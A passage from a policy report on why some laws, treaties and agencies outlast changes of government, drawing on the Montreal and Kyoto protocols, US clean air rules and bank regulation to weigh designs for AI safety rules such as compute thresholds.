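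Crowding also threatens agencies. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018), a later analysis of the same 142 agencies, found that survival depends partly on how many agencies compete for the same money and political support. It also calls earlier research on design and adaptation inconclusive, which is a reason to treat any single hazard ratio with care.

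### Duties that outlast the bodies

Congress rarely repeals major laws outright. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Repeals come in bursts, when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1994. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) adds that repeal becomes more likely as voters remove the coalition that passed a law, and less likely when the House and Senate are far apart politically.

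A law can also lose its force without being repealed. The Affordable Care Act survived more than fifty House and Senate votes to repeal it between 2013 and 2016. In 2017 Congress cut the penalty for not having health insurance to zero, so the duty to have insurance stayed in the statute but could no longer be enforced.

Counting repeals does not show what difference a law made, because a policy that loses one vote may win the next. *How long do policy changes matter?*, an economist's summary of a study of American referendums, addresses this problem. The study compares more than 800 state policies that have passed or failed since 1900 with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Policies that just passed and policies that just failed should be alike in most other ways, so a later difference between them is probably due to the vote itself.

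After a hundred years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The failed policies took effect because supporters tried again or lawmakers adopted them by another route. Winning a close vote therefore raised the chance of having the policy a century later by about 40 percentage points. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern, except that bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, much as California's SB 1047 did.

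Rules seem to last much longer than institutions when these results are compared with the agency figures, but part of the gap comes from how survival was counted. Lewis recorded an agency as ended even when its work carried on elsewhere, while the referendum study recorded a policy as surviving if any version of it remained. Federal programmes, which are somewhere between the two, look less durable when researchers count changes as well as endings. In a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cites work by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a programme in its first ten years has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially. At that rate, 60% to 66% of programmes would get through their first decade without either happening.

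The safest conclusion is that legal duties often outlive the bodies that first carried them out. For AI, this favours rules in one respect, since a duty to report incidents could pass from one agency to another. This durability helps less when a duty needs rare expertise. If a government breaks up a team that knows how to test frontier models, the office that takes over its mandate will lack the people to carry it out.

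### Why some policies take root

The referendum study found little sign that policies survive because voters grow to like them. The best-fitting explanation is that people stop paying attention. Referendums happen when interest in their subject is unusually high. Interest then falls, and few politicians want to reopen the question. Policies lasted less well if they affected more people directly, drew more news coverage before the vote, or could be expected to attract more interest later. AI is likely to attract more interest each year, so 80% is probably too hopeful for an AI law.

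Other scholars put more weight on the people who gain from a policy. Pierson (1994), in *Dismantling the Welfare State?*, studied why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes less than they had hoped. People notice at once when a government cuts their pension or housing benefit, and they organise against the cut, while each taxpayer saves only a little and hardly notices. *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* (University of Chicago) also reports that after about ten years a programme becomes steadily harder to change, partly because interest groups and officials have had time to build up around it.

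Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that a reform lasts when it leads people to invest in ways that depend on it. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, carriers rebuilt their networks around hub airports and new competitors entered the market. By the time the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set fares and routes, closed in 1985, going back would have meant undoing years of investment. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but it left the lobbyists and congressional committees as they were, and Congress soon began adding tax breaks again.

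AI safety laws are at a disadvantage in surviving a change of government because their main benefit is a disaster that does not happen. Nobody can identify the people they saved, so those people cannot form a lobby. Some designs create supporters anyway. A requirement for independent audits would give audit firms a reason to defend the law, and companies that had already paid to comply might want their rivals to keep paying too. A duty to publish a safety plan is easy to pass because it costs little, but it is also easy to repeal because companies have almost no investment to protect.

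Procedure protects laws as well. Repealing an American statute requires both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, and usually sixty votes in the Senate. But budget bills need only a simple majority there, which is how Congress cut the insurance penalty to zero. Laws are much less protected in countries where one party controls both the legislature and the executive. Lewis describes how governments there try to compensate by delivering a policy's benefits early, spreading them widely and helping the beneficiaries to organise.

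### Treaties and international bodies

No single government can abolish an international organisation, but its members can leave or lose interest. *Death of International Organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ended. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) assessed whether international economic organisations were doing their jobs. It classed about 10% as dead, 38% as "zombies" that still operated but made little progress toward their goals, and about 52% as fully alive. Staff seem to help, since *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2021) found that organisations with larger secretariats were more likely to survive.

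Treaties usually let a member withdraw after giving notice. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from over 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. States joined agreements far more often than they left them, but a treaty on AI would depend on two or three countries, and one exit by the United States or China could end it in practice. The United States normally joins a treaty only after two-thirds of voting senators approve, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, so one person's decision can end an agreement that took years to win.

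A treaty that survives may still achieve little. Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, combined 82 quantitative evaluations and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Among treaties on the environment, human rights and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results. An agreement to limit AI training would most resemble the security treaties, so its inspections and penalties would probably matter more than the number of governments that signed it.

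## What does environmental governance show?

Hoffman and colleagues found that environmental treaties, as a group, seldom had the effects their makers intended. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known exception. Its members have tightened it many times, while the same governments' later climate treaties have lost major members. American air pollution law allows similar comparisons within one country, because Congress wrote some limits as fixed numbers and left others to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Opponents have attacked both.

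Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, examines climate policy as one of four possible models for AI, alongside aviation safety, organic food and open-source software.

### A treaty that members can tighten by vote

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring, which no model had predicted. Two years later, before researchers had confirmed that CFCs were responsible, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to only a partial cut in CFCs.

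The original schedule, reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s. They could produce up to 15% more to supply developing countries. The halving would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Supporters therefore did not need a majority for the cut to go ahead.

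The members can also make deeper cuts through a procedure called adjustment, set out in Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology, at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat circulates any proposed change at least six months before the members meet.
3. The members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change.
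4. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after they receive formal notice. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause.

At first, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of all consumption, which favoured rich countries. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that test with separate majorities among developing countries and among other countries. The members have always reached consensus, but a country that resists knows it could lose a vote.

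Adjustment works only for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add a new one, the members must adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At London in June 1990, the members agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. This adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). An amendment from the same meeting, which added other chemicals, did not take effect until August 1992, more than two years after the meeting. In Copenhagen in 1992, the members brought the end date forward to 1996, a change the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* also records as binding on all parties. In just over five years, a promise to halve CFCs had become a promise to eliminate them, and no parliament had to vote on the new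 dates. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further rounds in 1995 and 1997, and others followed.

The 1990 amendment also created a fund through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India had stayed out of the Protocol until then, and both joined within two years of the London meeting. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries another reason to join.

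The Protocol led manufacturers to replace many ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but can trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016, at Kigali in Rwanda, the members agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades. HFCs were not on the Protocol's lists of controlled chemicals, so this took an amendment, which the US Senate did not approve until 2022. By then Congress had told the EPA to phase HFCs down, in a law that President Trump signed in December 2020. American chemical companies, which had invested in replacements for HFCs, had lobbied for that law.

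### Catching a hidden breach

In 2018, scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that CFC-11, one of the banned gases, was disappearing from the atmosphere only half as fast as it had been before 2012. They estimated new emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year, although governments were reporting almost no production. Researchers later used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a nonprofit, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas.

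The Protocol's members asked their expert panels to investigate, and China inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level. That is a good result for a treaty with mild penalties, but the breach did not appear in official reports for about six years. Scientists detected it because their governments had paid for decades of routine air sampling, mostly for research. The ozone layer is still on course to recover by around the middle of the century.

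An AI treaty would be harder to monitor because a secret training run releases no gas that anyone with the right instruments could detect in the air. Inspectors would need access to chips, data centres or electricity records, and a country could refuse it.

### Fixed targets and an open exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set national targets that together would have cut industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Members could change a country's target only with that country's written consent. Developing countries had no targets. Months before the treaty was finished, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that set targets for industrial countries but not developing ones, so although President Clinton signed the treaty, he never asked the Senate to approve it. President Bush rejected it in 2001.

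Canada had promised a 6% cut, but its emissions rose. Its government gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, as the treaty allowed, so it never had to make up the shortfall. The other shock was China's economic growth. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006, and Kyoto placed no limit on its emissions. In 2012 the members agreed a second round of targets, but these needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties and did not take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

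Most of the countries that kept their Kyoto targets in place met them, although the collapse of Soviet-era industry and the purchase of foreign credits accounted for much of that compliance. The protocol remained legally in force but covered a shrinking share of global emissions.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country instead sets its own pledge and must submit a new one every five years. The treaty binds countries to this procedure but not to any level of emissions. Nearly every government joined, partly because the commitment was so light. Leaving is also easy. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the UN climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris. The other members stayed when the United States left in 2020, so Paris has survived American elections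 better than one might expect. However, its members cannot vote to tighten anyone's pledge.

### Were CFCs just easy to replace?

Many scholars doubt that the voting procedure deserves much credit for Montreal's success. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to profit from selling substitutes. Cutting CFCs cost little and prevented many skin cancers, so the United States had reason to do it even alone. On this view, governments agreed to binding votes because they expected that complying with the results would cost them little. Cutting carbon emissions is harder because fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and a country that cuts its own emissions shares the benefit with everyone else.

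The treaty's handling of methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to fumigate soil, is a partial test. The gas came under the same adjustment procedure, expert panels and fund, but growers found it much harder to replace. Industrial countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but the members allowed exemptions for "critical" uses. That year the United States obtained exemptions covering more than a third of its earlier consumption. Californian strawberry growers kept using the gas for another decade.

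So the price of substitutes explains a lot of the speed. But the procedure also bound slower countries to each new deadline without waiting for their legislatures, which cheap substitutes alone could not have done. Even with methyl bromide, use fell year after year because growers had to justify each exemption to a technical committee. An AI developer told to stop at a given capability has no close substitute for the more capable model, so an AI treaty with Montreal's voting rules would probably work more like the methyl bromide controls than the CFC ones.

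### Two numbers in American law

The Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. Nobody knew how to build such cars at an acceptable price, and Congress chose these targets to force companies to find out. It also let the EPA grant one-year delays.

Carmakers fought the deadlines in court and in Congress. The EPA granted a delay in 1973, Congress added another in 1974 during the oil crisis, and the EPA allowed one more in 1975. In 1977 Congress rewrote the schedule, and carmakers had to meet the hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, five and six years late. Congress relaxed the required cut in nitrogen oxides to roughly 75%, and the original limit did not apply until 1994, 18 years late.

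Even so, the law worked. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, because manufacturers could see that each delay they won was only temporary. New cars now emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did. Opponents could postpone the limits, but to remove them they had to persuade Congress to vote openly for dirtier air, which they never did.

In 1990 Congress capped power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The law limited them to 8.95 million tons a year from 2010 and created tradable permits, each good for one ton. Companies cut emissions sooner and more cheaply than forecasters had expected. Researchers later found that the fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide killed far more people than Congress had supposed, so a much lower cap would have been worth its cost.

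The EPA had no power to lower the cap. In 2005 it tried to get around this with a rule that would make power plants in eastern states hand in two permits for every ton they emitted. If the rule had covered every plant in the country, it would have cut the effective cap to about 4.5 million tons. Permit prices had climbed above $1,500 in anticipation of tighter limits. In July 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not change the value Congress had given the permits, and the price fell by more than half. The EPA later replaced its rule with separate state-by-state permits, and by 2012 a national permit sold for less than a dollar.

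Emissions kept falling because of other rules and cheap natural gas. The cap is still law, but it no longer constrains anyone. Congress wrote both the car standards and the sulphur cap into statute as numbers. The car standards were too strict for what industry could do at the time, so carmakers had to catch up. The sulphur cap was too loose, since industry reached it easily, and only Congress could tighten it. SB 53's compute threshold is more like the sulphur cap, because better training methods let developers stay below it and only the legislature can change it.

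### An agency that denies its own authority

Congress never set a numerical limit on greenhouse gas emissions. It has funded climate research since the late 1970s but did not direct agencies to reduce emissions by regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). The EPA relied instead on general language in the Clean Air Act, which requires the agency to limit any pollutant from new vehicles that contributes to air pollution likely to endanger public health or welfare.

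Nineteen organisations petitioned the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and it refused in 2003. In 2007 the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act. The EPA then found in 2009 that six gases threatened health and welfare and that vehicles contributed to the problem. This endangerment finding legally obliged the agency to set standards, and it issued the first in 2010. The Act's broad wording from 1970 had covered a danger that few legislators had in mind, which is what supporters of flexible mandates hope for, but the first standard came more than ten years after the petition.

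The endangerment finding took much less time to undo. The EPA proposed to rescind it in August 2025 and published the final decision on 18 February 2026, along with the repeal of every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. The proposal had also attacked the science, drawing on a report the Energy Department commissioned from five scientists. A federal court ruled that the department had broken the law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced. In its final *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the EPA dropped the scientific argument and relied on the law instead. Citing *Loper Bright*, it read the Clean Air Act as covering pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also concluded that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperatures too little to matter.

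The choice of argument matters because a new administration could answer a scientific claim with a new finding. But if the courts agree that the EPA has no authority over these gases, no later administration can regulate them under the Act, warns Harvard EELP, the university's environmental and energy law programme. Only Congress could restore the power. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) points out that Congress never rejected the authority the EPA claimed in 2009 and built on it in later laws. That may not persuade the Supreme Court. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, while three of the four dissenters are, according to Georgetown Law's *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*.

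The agency's expertise didn't prevent any of this. The Congressional Research Service reports that the EPA's economists estimated in 2024 that the vehicle standards would bring net benefits, but their 2026 analysis found net benefits from repealing them in three of four scenarios. The later analysis left out the health effects of other pollutants. The repeal also ended the requirement that manufacturers measure and report the emissions the standards had limited.

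Public health groups sued on the day of publication, and 24 states and several cities and counties followed in March. A trade group for electric vehicles also sued. In April the challengers asked the court to postpone the main arguments while the EPA considered their complaint that the public never had a chance to comment on the agency's climate modelling, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. In August, Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog hostile to climate regulation, complained that the court still had not scheduled those arguments. The repeal has been in effect since 20 April, and *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reported that the case was still pending on 19 November.

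In June, carmakers urged the court not to reinstate the Biden climate standards and warned that complying would require "drastic actions", such as restricting sales of petrol cars (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). Patashnik's theory that reforms last when companies invest in them fits the electric vehicle group better than the large manufacturers, which still earn much of their money from combustion engines.

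In a related case, Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies under state law for climate damage, and the Justice Department has told the Supreme Court that such suits would displace the EPA as the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. Environmental lawyers quoted by Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, say the government can't claim that role for the EPA while the EPA denies having it. The Court heard the case on 5 October. The result matters to advocates of federal AI law because it bears on whether federal authority can still block state action after federal officials have stopped using it.

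### A soot limit the agency could not drop

By contrast, the EPA failed to drop its 2024 limit on fine soot, which had lowered the maximum from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Republican-led states and industry groups sued, and the Trump administration's EPA then sided with them and asked the court to strike down the limit. The court refused and upheld it in June 2026, according to Barry and Tigre (2026), in *Climate Litigation Updates (July 30, 2026)*.

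The same agency, under the same president, had less success here because the law is more explicit. The Clean Air Act orders the EPA to set limits on common pollutants such as soot at the level needed to protect public health, and to review them every five years, so nobody could plausibly argue that the agency lacks the authority. The administration can still weaken the limit, but it would have to collect evidence, take public comments and defend the change in court.

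### Standards without a penalty

Congress can also leave a rule alone and remove the reason to obey it. Since 1975 federal law has required carmakers to meet average fuel economy standards, which the Transportation Department sets. Before 2025, a company that missed the standard owed $17 for each tenth of a mile per gallon, multiplied by the number of vehicles it sold. A manufacturer that sold a million cars averaging two miles per gallon below the standard would have owed

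20 × $17 × 1,000,000 = $340 million.

In July 2025 Congress set the penalty to zero in a budget law. The department must still set standards, but a carmaker that ignores them now owes nothing. The change also hurt companies that had beaten the standard, because those that miss it no longer need to buy their credits. Republicans had done the same to the health insurance mandate in 2017. In both cases the duty stayed in the statute, so a later Congress could make it enforceable again by restoring the penalty amount, which is easier than passing a new programme.

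### Who can move the number

These cases differ more in who could tighten or loosen the limit, and how, than in whether they relied on a rule or an institution.

| Limit | Who can tighten it | Who can loosen or escape it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal's CFC cuts | Two-thirds of the members | The same vote, or exit after notice | Phase-out reached |
| Kyoto targets | Each country, for itself | Any country, by leaving | Covered a shrinking share of emissions |
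| 1970 car standards | Congress | Congress, and the EPA for a year at a time | Met, years late |
| 1990 sulphur cap | Congress | Congress | Still law, no longer a constraint |
| Vehicle greenhouse gas standards | The EPA, under general words | The EPA | Repealed, with the case in court |
| Soot limit | The EPA, under a specific duty | The EPA, with evidence and public comment | Upheld against the EPA's own request |
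| Fuel economy standards | The Transportation Department | The department, or Congress by removing the penalty | In force without a penalty |

A fixed number can be a good choice when legislators set it well ahead of current practice, because delay is then the most likely way for it to fail, and supporters can keep fighting for the original figure. It works badly when the danger turns out to be worse than legislators thought. That risk is greater for AI compute thresholds than it was for car standards, which limited the pollutants themselves, because more efficient training methods can produce equally dangerous models with less compute.

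Broad discretion let the EPA respond to climate change without a new law, but it also let a later administration argue that the agency had never had that power. An AI agency that relied on a general consumer protection or national security statute would be vulnerable to the same argument, however careful its work had been. CAISI is even more vulnerable because it has no statute of its own.

The soot limit and the Montreal Protocol held up best. In each, the text specifies what officials must control, gives them explicit power to change the limit, and requires regular evidence-based reviews. The Protocol also made the next cut automatic unless members voted to stop it. American AI bills could do the same by lowering a threshold on a fixed schedule unless an agency publishes evidence for keeping it. The sulphur case and the export controls on supercomputers both suggest that officials also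 need the power to replace the measure itself.

Neither example settles how such a design would fare against determined opponents. The soot ruling is one decision, and the administration may still write a weaker standard that survives review. The Montreal Protocol has never faced a major member that wanted to keep making CFCs openly and was rich enough to ignore a trade ban. The United States and China could both be in that position on AI.

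## What does financial regulation show?

The Montreal Protocol never faced opponents like large banks, which are rich and often profit from whatever a rule forbids. Since 1933 the United States has tried to restrain them with an outright ban, a capital ratio, a size threshold and a regulator designed to withstand hostile politicians. All four weakened at some point, rarely through full repeal.

### The undefined word in Glass-Steagall

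Commercial banks take deposits and make loans. Investment banks underwrite securities, meaning they buy new shares or bonds from the issuer and resell them to investors. In the 1920s many firms did both. After thousands of banks failed in the Depression, Congress separated the two businesses through provisions of the Banking Act of 1933 that became known as the Glass-Steagall Act. Jackson (1996), in *Glass-Steagall Act Modernization?*, gives three purposes for the separation: to keep banks sound, to prevent self-dealing and to limit stock market speculation. In a typical case of self-dealing, a bank would sell its depositors the bonds of a company that owed the bank money.

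One provision barred banks from affiliating with any company "engaged principally" in underwriting most securities, but Congress never defined "principally". In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that a bank's sister company could underwrite some otherwise forbidden securities if they brought in no more than 5% of its revenue. Two federal appeals courts accepted this approach, according to *Banks and the Securities Business*. The Fed then extended the permission to corporate bonds and shares, with stricter "firewalls" between the sister companies and their banks, and raised the limit to 10% in September 1989, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

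The San Francisco Fed's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* found that by the mid-1990s the busiest subsidiaries were close to the 10% limit, which may have kept them from building up a business in shares. The Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) raised the limit to 25% of revenue, effective March 1997. A subsidiary that earned $900 million a year from government bonds, which banks had always been free to trade, could earn another $100 million from forbidden securities under the 10% limit and $300 million under the 25% limit. It could also raise these amounts by trading more government bonds.

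Congress had meanwhile tried and failed to change the law. A history by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, describes a 1987 bill that would originally have given banks new powers but ended up temporarily forbidding regulators to grant them. A 1991 bill began as an attempt to repeal Glass-Steagall and ended as a much narrower law. So the Fed made much of the change that Congress had not passed by reinterpreting the existing law. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, which owned a large investment bank, even though existing law would have forced the new company to sell some of its businesses within a few years. By the time Congress repealed the ban on affiliation in November 1999, 45 bank holding companies had securities subsidiaries under the Fed's rules.

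The Act formally survived for 66 years, but it had stopped keeping the two businesses apart well before the end. A change in a rule's effect while its text stays the same is often called drift. Here a regulator that thought the rule outdated contributed to the drift. A sceptical official could read the loose wording of New York's RAISE bill just as generously.

### Did the repeal cause the 2008 crisis?

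Those who blame the repeal point to Citigroup, which the 1998 merger created. It needed $45 billion of public capital in 2008, and the government agreed to share losses on about $300 billion of its assets. The economist Joseph Stiglitz has argued that the repeal also spread investment bankers' appetite for risk to firms that held ordinary people's savings. Both points suggest that keeping the separation would have left the largest banks smaller and more cautious.

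Defenders of the repeal answer that most of the firms at the centre of the crisis did not combine the two businesses in the way the Act forbade. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks without a large deposit business, AIG was an insurer, and Washington Mutual failed because of ordinary home loans. Glass-Steagall had never stopped banks from making bad mortgages or buying many of the bonds backed by them. The repeal also made some rescues easier by letting JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns and Bank of America buy Merrill Lynch. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants the separation back, conceded in 2012 that it would probably not have prevented the crisis.

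The defenders are more convincing about the cause of the crisis, but the critics' point about size remains plausible. Much of the damage at Citigroup came from a different weakness. The capital rules had encouraged banks to hold assets in investment vehicles kept off their balance sheets, and in December 2007 Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets from its own.

### How banks worked around the Basel ratio

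A bank's capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors that meets in Switzerland, agreed in 1988 that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Each asset counts for more or less according to its supposed risk. Here is an invented bank with $100 million of assets, under the 1988 weights:

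| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $20 million | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to other banks | $10 million | 20% | $2 million |
| Home mortgages | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
| Loans to companies | $30 million | 100% | $30 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $52 million |

The bank needs 8% × $52 million = $4.16 million of capital.

Securitisation let the bank cut that figure without cutting much of its risk. A bank securitises loans by moving them into a separate legal vehicle, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. Suppose the bank moves its $30 million of company loans into a vehicle that raises money through short-term debt, and promises to lend to the vehicle if investors stop buying that debt. The 1988 agreement required no capital against such promises if they lasted a year or less. The bank's risk-weighted assets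 fall to $22 million and its required capital to $1.76 million. This frees $2.4 million, enough to support another $30 million of company loans. If investors stop buying the vehicle's debt, as they did in 2007, the bank has to fund the old loans again, and it has twice as many company loans as before with no more capital.

Banks had a simpler method for mortgages. From 2001, American rules gave top-rated mortgage securities a risk weight of 20%. If the bank swapped its $40 million of mortgages for such securities, the capital it needed against them would fall from $1.6 million to $640,000. Its ratio would still equal 8%, and supervisors could enforce that ratio perfectly even as it became less informative about the bank. Compute thresholds can become less informative in the same way.

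The committee's standards bind nobody until national regulators write them into their own rules, but it has revised them repeatedly. In 1996 it added a charge for trading losses, and in 2004 it let large banks estimate many of their own risk weights, which gave them a new way to reduce their capital. In 2010, after the crisis, it raised the minimum share of common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, from 2% to 4.5%, with a further buffer of 2.5%. It also backed up the risk-weighted requirements with a minimum of 3% of total assets and commitments, which is less precise but harder to game because it uses no risk weights. In the example, the bank would need at least $3 million however it rearranged its loans.

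More than 100 countries adopted the 1988 standard. Big banks wanted similar rules for their foreign rivals, and regulators could make it harder for banks from countries with weak rules to operate abroad. AI testing bodies in different countries could similarly agree on shared methods without waiting for a treaty. The committee's weakness is that each member decides how much of a revision to adopt and when.

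In the United States, for example, three agencies proposed in July 2023 to implement the committee's last big package, from 2017, in a form that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements substantially. Banks campaigned against the proposal, and it never took effect. In March 2026 the same agencies proposed a replacement that would formally rescind the 2023 version (Holland & Knight, 2026). Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) reports that the main size threshold for the new framework would rise from $100 billion in assets to $700 billion. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), the proposal would also stop banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk, closing one of the routes that the 2004 revision had opened.

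The rest of the package is much looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* finds that this and other recent rules would together cut required Tier 1 capital, the higher-quality part, by 5.6% to 7.9% on average, depending on the type of bank. Comments closed on 18 June 2026, and a final rule would take effect two quarters after the agencies adopt it, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). The agencies were able to reverse direction within three years without a new law because they had written the 2023 proposal under delegated authority.

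### Silicon Valley Bank and the size threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the crisis, required stricter oversight of every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies faced annual stress tests and tighter liquidity rules, and they had to plan for their own collapse. Smaller banks complained that the threshold covered firms whose failure would threaten nobody else. In 2015, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, was among those who asked Congress to raise it.

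In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. It let the Fed keep applying the stricter rules to companies between $100 billion and $250 billion, but in 2019 the Fed relaxed most of them.

Silicon Valley Bank then grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $209 billion at the end of 2022. Most of its deposits came from technology companies and exceeded the limit for federal insurance. It had put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, and its total equity was $16 billion. Its capital ratio still looked healthy because government-backed bonds had low risk weights and accounting rules let the bank leave those losses out of its capital. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on other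 bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

The old threshold would have exposed Silicon Valley Bank's problem months earlier. The Fed's own review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr and published in April 2023, found that the bank would have fallen short of the older liquidity requirement by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023. Stress tests might have helped less, because the Fed's scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis.

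The review criticized the supervisors at least as harshly. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had seen weaknesses in how it managed its cash and its exposure to interest rates, but they were slow to act and rated its management satisfactory until 2022. So a regulator with full access and good information also failed, which counts against the idea that capable staff can make up for a weak rule.

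Barr's review connected the two failures, finding that Fed policy after 2018 pushed supervisors to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before they acted. Michelle Bowman, a fellow governor who now holds Barr's former post, objected that an independent outsider should have written the review. Critics of Barr's account also correctly point out that the 2018 law left the Fed all the power it needed over a bank of this size. This suggests that officials can also take the loosening of a rule as a signal to be less demanding when they enforce it.

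Two more banks failed that spring, Signature and First Republic, and each also had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. Neither had a holding company, so most of the stricter Dodd-Frank standards, which applied to holding companies, would not have covered them even with a $50 billion threshold. A size threshold can be gamed or outgrown, and it can also miss a dangerous firm because of how the firm is organised. Drafters who use a developer's revenue to trigger AI duties will have to decide which affiliates' revenue to count.

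### A consumer bureau that could not be starved

Dodd-Frank also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over consumer protection powers that seven agencies had shared. Its supporters expected Congress to turn hostile, so they kept it out of the annual budget. Instead, the director asks the Federal Reserve for money, up to a cap of 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for labour costs. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by seven votes to two in 2024. The bureau has a single director, who serves a five-year term and was protected from dismissal until a Supreme Court ruling in 2020.

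This design protected the bureau from Congress but gave great power to whoever ran it. In 2018 an acting director appointed by President Trump requested no money for one quarter. In February 2025 another acting director, Russell Vought, did the same and ordered the staff to stop work. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), by the inspector general who audits the bureau, describes what followed. In one two-week pay period, employees recorded paid leave equal to the full-time hours of about 1,447 people. The bureau paused 274 examinations of financial firms and 80 investigations, and later dropped 18 of its lawsuits. In April 2025 Vought sent dismissal notices to more than 1,400 of its 1,623 employees, and a federal judge blocked them the next day.

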